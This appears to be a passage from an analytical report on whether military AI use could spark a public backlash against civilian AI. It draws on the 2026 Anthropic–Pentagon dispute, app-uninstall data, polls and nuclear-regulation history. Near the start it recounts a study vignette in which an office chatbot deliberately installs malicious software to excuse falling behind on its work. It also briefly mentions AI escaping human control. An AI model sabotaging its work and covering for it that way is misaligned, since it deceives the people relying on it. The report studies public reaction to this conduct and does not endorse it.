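More than one model may be true, since messages about nuclear weapons changed opinion of nuclear energy and vice versa. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot support causal claims and call for research on whether public controversies change attitudes over time.

Experiments on misbehaving chatbots show that one AI system can damage the reputation of others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 720 Americans to read about an office assistant, described to some as a chatbot and to others as a human. In one version the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and in another it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to act immorally.

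The chatbot's misconduct worsened its own rating from 2.63 to 4.53 and the rating of chatbots in general from 2.74 to 3.93, nearly two-thirds as much. A human assistant's misconduct had a similar effect on ratings of human assistants in general. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. Misconduct still lowered opinion of AIs in general, but no longer affected opinion of humans in general.

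These results make it plausible that military AI could harm public opinion of civilian AI. But the AI in the story behaved badly, whereas signing a Pentagon contract does not change how a company's chatbot behaves. Participants also answered right after reading the story, which was set in an invented office rather than a war.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video with AI, because its analysts had more footage than they could watch. The software would learn to pick out objects such as vehicles and people. Google supplied some of the technology, and many of its employees learned of this from press reports in March 2018.

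More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, along with surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

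*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 campaigns against AI systems and found that success was often partial or reversible. The campaign against Project Maven fits that description. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and two of its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development.

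The Maven protest came from people who built the technology, and customers did not join it in any visible numbers. Revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose by 18 per cent in 2019. Consumers showed little sign of reacting in 2025 either. According to market data reported by the technology news site 9to5Mac (2026), Google Gemini's share of Americans' daily chatbot use grew from 14.7 per cent in January 2025 to 25.1 per cent a year later. Few users probably noticed a change to a policy document, so this growth is weak evidence that they approved of it.

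### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was much more prominent. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

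Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the contract and label Anthropic a national security risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. That label usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

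Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's position, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Many people doubted that the safeguards were as strong as Anthropic's, and some accused OpenAI of opportunism. Altman later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and promised more protection against surveillance of Americans.

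OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 without causing a similar reaction. The reaction was stronger in 2026 because a rival had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, which gave people a simple comparison and another company to switch to.

Some employees also objected. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of hardware resigned in protest. Almost 40 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's concerns.

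Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two legal powers against it. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the department's views on the use of AI (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

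On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

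The court rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier, so they are weak evidence of whether the public accepts military AI. But the appeals ruling makes it riskier for a company to sell a model to the Pentagon while restricting how the model is used. If fewer companies set such limits, people who object to military uses will have fewer chatbots to switch to.

### What the uninstall figures measure

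The most quoted evidence of a public backlash is that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped by 295 per cent. This figure, an estimate by the app analytics company Sensor Tower, means that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as they had the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

Lee does not say how many people uninstalled the app on either day, so the 295 per cent figure does not show what share of users left. Other Sensor Tower estimates give a better idea of the scale.

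| Measure | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, US | +295% | 28 February with the day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, US | +200% | Daily average for 28 February to 3 March with the previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT daily users, US | −13% | 28 February with the day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, US | −2% | Early March with the previous week |
| Claude downloads, US | +51% | 28 February with the day before |

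Daily users of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent from Friday to Saturday, but part of that fall is probably normal because many people use it for work or study. Compared with the previous week, which largely avoids this problem, the fall was only 2 per cent. The protest involved many more uninstalls than a normal day, but they were few compared with the number of users.

People also protested in ways that required less commitment. A Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews on 2 March alone.

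The effect on uninstalls lasted for weeks. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, reports that American uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about 200 per cent above the app's average. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports further Sensor Tower data showing year-over-year increases of 413 per cent in March and 132 per cent in April.

Comparing uninstalls with the previous year exaggerates the protest because far more people now have the app. ChatGPT's monthly users grew by about 62 per cent in a year, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Allowing for that growth, a user was roughly three times as likely to uninstall ChatGPT in March 2026 as a year earlier, and about 1.4 times as likely in April. These estimates are rough because the user and uninstall figures may cover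 different countries and months, but they suggest that most of the surge had passed by the end of April.

### Leaving ChatGPT without leaving AI

Many of the people who left ChatGPT appear to have moved to another chatbot. Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States that weekend, and Huang reports that it had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. Some users posted guides to moving accounts from ChatGPT to Claude. Their switch to another chatbot suggests that the Pentagon contract did not turn them against civilian AI.

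The people who switched also didn't move to a company that refused military work. Amodei said Anthropic was still willing to work with the armed forces within its limits, and Claude was already part of the campaign against Iran. In April S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) noted reports that US forces were still using Claude during the dispute. TechSpot mentions a later report that the NSA was using Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, for offensive cyber operations. Some of those who switched may not have known this, and others may have accepted military AI in general but objected to surveillance, autonomous weapons or OpenAI's behaviour.

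The boycott had other causes too. QuitGPT, the campaign that urged people to cancel ChatGPT, started before the Pentagon deal. Its complaints included a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. Its Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the deal, according to its operator. In June 2026, Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* described a youth-led campaign concerned about OpenAI's power, influence and future ambitions.

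Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports the campaign's claim that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT by June. That would be 0.07 per cent of the app's billion monthly users at the time, and some may not have kept their pledge. The timing of the uninstalls strongly suggests that the Pentagon deal triggered them, but people who already disliked the company's politics may have seen the deal as one more reason to leave.

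ChatGPT recovered quickly by most measures. By mid-March it was the top free iPhone app again, and 9to5Mac called the backlash "short-lived". In May it became the fastest mobile app to reach a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Sensor Tower also projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier.

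ChatGPT did lose market share to its competitors, but it had been doing so for some time. According to 9to5Mac, its share of daily American chatbot users fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026, before the dispute. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put its share among seven leading apps at 38.7 per cent in March, after four consecutive monthly declines.

Claude probably gained users partly because of the dispute. Its share of daily users rose from about 4 per cent in February to 10 per cent in March. But the app was already climbing the rankings in Apple's American store before the Pentagon deal. It rose from 124th in late January to the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements mocked OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also made switching easier by releasing a tool that imports a user's history from other chatbots.

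The OpenAI boycott resembles the campaign against Dow over napalm, except that few of Dow's critics were its customers, while ChatGPT users could leave in minutes. Being able to leave so quickly makes a boycott easier to start, but it also lets people act on an objection without giving up AI.

### General opinion in two surveys

A boycott of one company could still mean that people are turning against AI as a whole. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps to test this. The centre asked the same questions of 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

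| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government regulation of AI has not gone far enough | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only opposition to data centres clearly changed. The confidence intervals for the other changes include zero, so those changes could be chance. People's expectations of AI became, if anything, slightly less negative, and the result was similar when the centre compared only people who took part in both waves.

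However, the February–March wave combines answers from before the dispute with answers from during or after it. Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic on the eleventh day of the 32-day survey. If the centre collected its answers evenly, about two-thirds came during or after the dispute. A lasting six-point rise in negative opinion would then have raised the wave's average by four points, leaving a difference of only two points between the waves. The survey therefore rules out a very large lasting shift but not a moderate one. It is a better test if most people answered in the early days, as often happens in online surveys.

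The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that people were using AI less. The share who said they used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Students use AI less in summer, which may explain part of the fall, but daily use also fell among people over 65, from 17 to 11 per cent. These findings conflict with the rapid growth in the app figures. However, the app figures are largely global, while the survey covers only American adults and relies on their memory of their own use. A reaction to military AI is one of many possible causes of the decline.

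The centre did not ask what people thought of military AI in either wave. It asked about 13 areas that AI might affect, and the closest to defence was competition with China. In June and July, 69 per cent expected AI to harm personal privacy, 61 per cent children's safety online and 58 per cent jobs. These worries could worsen opinion of AI even if no army used it.

Purely local issues can strongly affect opinion, as data centres show. People living near one may face higher electricity prices, heavy water use and noise, while its customers live elsewhere. The Atlantic Council cites a study that found local opposition had blocked 20 data centre projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025, well before the dispute. The war in Iran and reported attacks on data centres in the Persian Gulf might have added to concern in 2026, but the complaints reported in the United States are mainly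 about energy, water and land.

The Atlantic Council also cites an NBC News poll, taken in March after the dispute, in which 57 per cent of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The poll is a poor measure of the dispute's effect without an earlier result for the same question. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 60 per cent of Americans already distrusted AI somewhat or fully.

### The seven conditions applied to AI

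People had a few months to react to the events of 2026, but the earlier cases suggest that a backlash can take much longer. The seven conditions used to compare those cases can show which kinds of civilian AI are most exposed to backlash. As with drones, whether the conditions apply depends on the use.

| Civilian use | Known origin | Mass killing | Same hazard | Imposed | Little benefit | Same operator | Dispensable | Reaction so far |
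|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots people choose | Part | Part | No | No | No | Part | Part | Brief boycott of one company |
| AI that makes decisions about people | Part | Part | No | Yes | Often | Part | Yes | Protests and lawsuits over particular systems |
| Local data centres | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Majority opposition in the US |
| Very powerful future AI | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Unclear | Part | Yes | Worry, and campaigns to slow development |

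Chatbots are rated "part" for known origin because the Pentagon paid for much early AI research, but most people first met modern AI as a civilian product. Many have since heard of its military use in Ukraine or Iran. Chlorine is a closer comparison than GPS or nuclear power because it was also in civilian use before it became a weapon, and people went on drinking chlorinated water after the gas attack at Ypres.

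AI is partly associated with mass killing. There has been no equivalent of Hiroshima that people blame on AI, but reports of AI-assisted strikes have raised the possibility of one. Some people also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe without any war.

Civilian and military AI only partly share an operator. A company may train one model and sell versions of it to both the public and the Pentagon, but the armed forces run theirs on separate networks. In this respect, AI is closer to the early nuclear industry than to the internet, which separated more clearly from the military before most civilians began using it. Sharing a supplier can also damage trust, because if a company hid a failure in its military work, customers would have reason to wonder whether it was also hiding problems with its chatbot.

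Chatbots have the strongest protection against a backlash, because people choose them, benefit directly and can switch suppliers. Many people use them every day, as they did the internet in 2013, when people kept their online accounts after learning about NSA surveillance. In the summer Annenberg wave, 29 per cent of frequent AI users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 54 per cent of those who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who dislike it may avoid it.

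People do not have that protection from AI that others use on them. A job applicant cannot opt out of an employer's screening software, nor can a pedestrian avoid being identified by a police camera that recognises faces. Pi and colleagues give the example of British students who forced the government to withdraw an exam-grading algorithm in 2020, though it had no link to war. If an agency used the same AI system to find enemy soldiers abroad and to watch people at home, the military connection could add to the resentment people already felt at having no choice. Fear of this kind of surveillance was one of the main issues in the Anthropic dispute.

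Very powerful AI has the most in common with nuclear power. Refusing to use AI would not protect anyone from a system that escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon. People who feared such an outcome would have to act through politics, as opponents of reactors did. A widely reported military accident could affect opinion of AI as Three Mile Island affected opinion of nuclear power, by giving people a specific event to connect with a vague fear.

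The personal benefits of civilian AI could limit a backlash against it. Nuclear power gave households few benefits they could notice, whereas chatbot users know what they would lose without chatbots. But people might keep using a chatbot while supporting strict controls on the company that makes it, so the number of users is a poor guide to whether a backlash is coming.

### An experiment on spillover

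Researchers could test the direction of spillover by adapting the experiments on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. They would recruit a representative sample, ask people about civilian and military AI, and randomly assign them a week later to read one of five short news reports:

- a neutral report about something unrelated to AI or war
- an air strike that killed civilians after human officers chose the wrong target
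- the same strike, after AI from the maker of a popular chatbot chose the target
- the same strike, after AI from a specialist defence company chose the target
- a civilian chatbot that gave a customer harmful advice

Everyone would then answer the same questions about military and civilian AI. The report of a strike chosen by human officers serves as a comparison, because reading about civilian deaths might make people gloomier about everything. If opinion of civilian AI fell further after reports of strikes chosen by AI, the researchers could attribute the difference to the AI. Comparing the two AI suppliers would show whether people blame the technology or the company that sells it to both soldiers and civilians. The report on harmful advice would test whether bad news about civilian AI changes opinion of military AI.

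The effects may be small, so the groups would need to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about:

*n* = 16 × (*s* / *d*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If answers on a scale from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 900 people in each of five groups, or 4,500 in all.

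People's survey answers may not match their behaviour, so the researchers could also offer participants a choice between a month's chatbot subscription and a small payment. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted after people had stopped thinking about the news report.

An experiment might find that military uses of AI lower opinion of civilian AI without showing why. A report of a mistaken AI strike could have this effect because people dislike the military use, or because the mistake makes all AI look unreliable. It would help to show other participants a version in which the AI hits the right target, since a mistake could not explain any fall in opinion in that group.

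An experiment also cannot reproduce weeks of news coverage, arguments with friends and political leaders taking sides. To measure their effects, researchers would need to survey a large panel of people about military and civilian AI every month. They would then have a baseline from before the next dispute or military accident. The Annenberg survey missed having one by only a few weeks.

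## What would a backlash do to AI safety rules?

If news of AI in war turned people against the technology, the effect on safety would depend on how governments responded. Public hostility to earlier technologies has led governments to create an independent regulator, to impose costly restrictions of doubtful value, and to pass laws that bind civilians but not armed forces. Governments have also overridden it when they feared falling behind a rival.

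### How critics broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for protecting the public from reactors. The AEC was also making nuclear weapons and encouraging companies to build the reactors it regulated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, calls these roles "inseparable and incompatible" in many respects.

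By the late 1960s critics could point to the heat that power stations released into rivers and lakes. The stations returned cooling water about 6 to 11 °C warmer, which can harm fish, and nuclear plants wasted more heat than coal plants did. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to regulate this, arguing that the law covered only radiation. Pressure on the utilities worked better. By 1971 most reactors planned for inland waters included cooling systems, because companies found lawsuits, delays and a bad reputation more expensive than cooling towers.

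A more serious dispute concerned emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to flood a reactor's core if a burst pipe drains it. Small-scale tests cast doubt on whether these systems would work. According to a history by the NRC, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 the AEC hurriedly published interim standards. Critics called them meaningless and demanded the closure of all 11 plants then operating.

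Concessions did little to restore trust in the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1969 two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory estimated that its radiation limits would allow 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the maximum dose. Most specialists thought the real risk was far smaller, since plants usually released less than 3 per cent of what the limits allowed. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases to about a hundredth of the existing limits, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the change.

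In July 1971 a federal court found that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had made "a mockery" of a new law on environmental reviews. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, chose not to appeal and told the industry that the agency would now act as a "referee". Congress went further and split the AEC, under a law that President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a new energy agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over reactor research and the weapons programme.

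Most Americans still supported nuclear power in 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the change came from lawsuits, scientists' objections and pressure in Congress rather than from majority opposition. Supporters of nuclear power also wanted the split, according to the NRC's *Our History*. The Vietnam War contributed indirectly by making people distrust government experts in general.

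American opinion on AI favours a similar separation. In the February 2026 Morning Consult poll, people most often trusted an independent scientific or ethics board to make decisions about AI, though only 22 per cent chose one. The military and AI companies each got 14 per cent. A government that buys AI for its armed forces while writing safety rules for the same suppliers has a conflict of interest much like the AEC's.

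### What changed after Three Mile Island

The new agency, the NRC, tightened its rules after specific failures. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that burned the cables of safety equipment. The NRC then wrote new fire protection rules.

At Three Mile Island four years later, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light wrongly indicated that the valve had closed, and operators who thought the system had too much water cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The NRC, which had concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks, then gave more attention to small equipment faults, operator training, control room design and emergency plans for the surrounding area.

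These rules addressed what had gone wrong, and public alarm made it harder for the industry to resist them. No American power reactor has melted down since, but meltdowns were already rare, so it is unclear from the record alone how much the rules helped.

### Did hostility make reactors safer or only more expensive?

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a much less favourable account. The group attributes "crippling" nuclear regulation largely to public outcry and says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The group also says regulators are biased towards blocking things, because people blame officials for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something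 useful.

The cost figures need care. Engineers usually expect a product to get cheaper as companies make more of it:

*C* = *C*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *C*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the total built so far and *b* measures how quickly builders learn. The learning rate, 100 × (1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>), is the percentage by which the unit cost falls each time the total doubles. Guidelines for new reactors often assume about 6 per cent. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated −115 per cent for 107 American plants, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Three doublings at that rate make a plant about ten times as expensive, while three at 6 per cent would make it 17 per cent cheaper.

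A tenfold rise in cost is therefore believable, but safety rules were only one of its causes. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The cost of containment buildings, which are meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that rise. Workers at recent plants have been up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. Costs were also already rising before the Three Mile Island accident.

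Regulation may still have contributed to the rise in indirect costs, however. A 1988 government account attributed the rise to new safety rules and codes, designs that changed while builders were at work, demanding inspections and the low morale that followed. Most of these are reactions to regulation. The expense therefore seems to have come partly from rules that kept changing during construction, and a government could avoid such changes without accepting more danger.

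Comparisons with other countries also suggest that strict safety need not ruin an industry. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that nuclear costs in France fell when the same firm built several plants of one model, and that Japanese costs were stable from 1980 to 2011. Pielke concludes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the American cost increase "reflected policy choice" and was not inevitable.

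### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The word "exclusively" matters because many AI systems have several uses. Recital 24, an introductory paragraph of the law, explains how the exclusion applies to such systems.

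| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army uses target-finding software that a company sells only to armies | No |
| The company sells the same software to police forces as well | Yes, the company must comply |
| The army lends its software to a flood rescue service | Yes, for the rescue work |
| The army uses an ordinary commercial chatbot to plan operations | Not to the army's use, but the company must still comply for its civilian customers |

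The recital gives two reasons for the exclusion. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the legislators considered international law a better framework for AI that armed forces use to kill. The exclusion did not require a public backlash. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, already left out military systems, and national governments later had the exclusion extended to national security.

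The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, which would limit what a backlash could achieve. If AI chose the wrong target in a strike and angry Europeans persuaded the EU to tighten the Act, employers, banks and police forces would face stricter rules, but the targeting software would still be exempt. The drone laws that American states passed in 2013 similarly restricted local police while missile strikes abroad continued.

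Governments can bind their armed forces, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that required a separate treaty with its own inspectors.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement with 128 members. The convention restricts particular weapons, including blinding lasers, through separate protocols, and its members decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most participating governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol.

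The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to that. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes in the text:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- On Friday afternoon the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- That night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
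- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

A mandate to negotiate a protocol commits governments to work towards binding rules, while a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument lets them draft a text without deciding whether it will be binding. According to JURIST, a legal news service, a group of experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then choose between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework. Either Russia or the United States could block the binding version.

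Russia said the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary rules. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and again asked for binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating such rules or were open to it.

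Public opinion has had little influence on the talks about autonomous weapons. Most people in the 2018 Ipsos survey opposed these weapons, but under a consensus rule one government can block a proposal that all the others support, including those whose voters feel strongly about the issue.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere. After a review conference of the same convention failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty. More than 160 eventually joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they wanted mines to defend their borders. Many of the same governments might reason the same way about autonomous weapons.

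### Competition with China

The argument that rules help rivals also affects civilian AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, even though leaders of the companies building the most powerful models have asked for a slowdown.

American voters find this argument less persuasive than their president does. In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters (Napolitan News Service, 2026), 43 per cent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33 per cent were more worried that strict rules might let countries such as China take the lead. The rest were unsure. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers.

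Voters who want stricter rules may still struggle to get them. In September 2026, 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The French anti-nuclear movement had the same difficulty because no major party would take up its cause.

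### What Americans want from AI rules

Support for regulating AI is broad, whoever asks the question.

| Poll in 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, 13% enough |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, 9% opposed them |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 91% thought it important to set up guardrails for AI |
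| AP-NORC, September | 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, September | About 80% thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control |

Both Democrats and Republicans gave these answers. AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to either no regulation or a ban. The institute campaigns for such standards, but its result agrees with the independent polls.

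It is much harder to tell whether military uses of AI have anything to do with this. AP-NORC's published list of priorities includes workers, the environment, the economy, innovation and competition with China, but not weapons. Quinnipiac University found in September that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Those who gave the first answer might have been thinking of war, fraud or terrorism.

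The March poll by Quinnipiac University found that 74 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 51 per cent opposed the military using it to select targets. The published results do not show how these answers overlap, but given the totals, between 25 and 51 per cent must have held both views. At least 23 per cent therefore wanted more regulation without opposing AI target selection.

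The timing also suggests that most of the demand has other sources. In April 2025, ten months before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 69 per cent already thought the government was doing too little. The rise to 74 per cent is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 56 to 70 per cent.

People want rules for military AI when pollsters ask about it. A March 2026 poll for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) found that three-quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the February poll by Morning Consult, 54 per cent were very concerned about weapons that choose their own targets, nearly as many as the 56 per cent who were very concerned about misinformation. Military AI seems to be one of many worries behind the demand for regulation,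 and there is no sign in these polls that it is the main one.

A pollster could settle the question by asking supporters of regulation to give their reasons in their own words, as Pew did with opponents of nuclear power.

### The disagreement among people who worry about AI risk

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe would welcome more public hostility to it. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that advocates should take their case to the public as well as to officials and companies. On this view, public pressure lets politicians consider measures that experts working quietly inside institutions could not win.

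AI Impacts supports part of this argument, despite its complaints about nuclear regulation. It thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI against the rules as villainous, as they would see building an illegal reactor. A company that broke nuclear rules would lose its reputation as well as pay fines. The break-up of the AEC also supports Elmore's side, because it gave the critics of the 1970s an independent regulator.

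Others expect hostility to produce the wrong rules. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the same forum debate that a pause in AI development would backfire. She said safety researchers would have only older models to test their ideas on, and development would move to countries with looser rules or continue in secret. Belrose was writing about a deliberate pause, a more careful measure than an angry public might demand.

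The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust, stall the technology and leave the United States behind its rivals. It therefore wants the government to keep the experts who could help prevent one. It cites analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. That figure probably overstates the accident's effect, since American orders and public support were already falling.

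Much of the disagreement is about whether public hostility would affect the most dangerous systems. So far it has been strongest against data centres, the most visible part of the industry. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community. When the pollster offered opponents three possible reasons, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Blocking data centres might slow AI down, but companies can build them elsewhere, and a rule that addressed these complaints would not require anyone to test a model.

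Slowing AI may also protect people less than slowing nuclear power did. AI Impacts points out that halving the number of reactors roughly halves the risk from them, whereas a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Inspectors can also recognise a reactor under construction much more easily than they can tell whether a data centre is training a powerful model or updating a search engine. A backlash that halved civilian AI sales could leave the greatest danger untouched, particularly if the most capable models were running on military networks.

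The state of regulation when an accident happens may matter as much as the strength of public feeling. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the United States had a four-year-old specialist safety agency and about 70 working reactors that would have been hard to replace. It responded by improving training and emergency planning. Italy had only a few reactors at the time of Chernobyl, and it closed them all after a referendum in 1987.

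AI is already harder to give up than Italy's reactors were, because so many people and companies use it. But the United States has no agency that licenses powerful AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. If a serious accident happened before such an agency existed, Congress would have to design it and its rules while the public was still angry.
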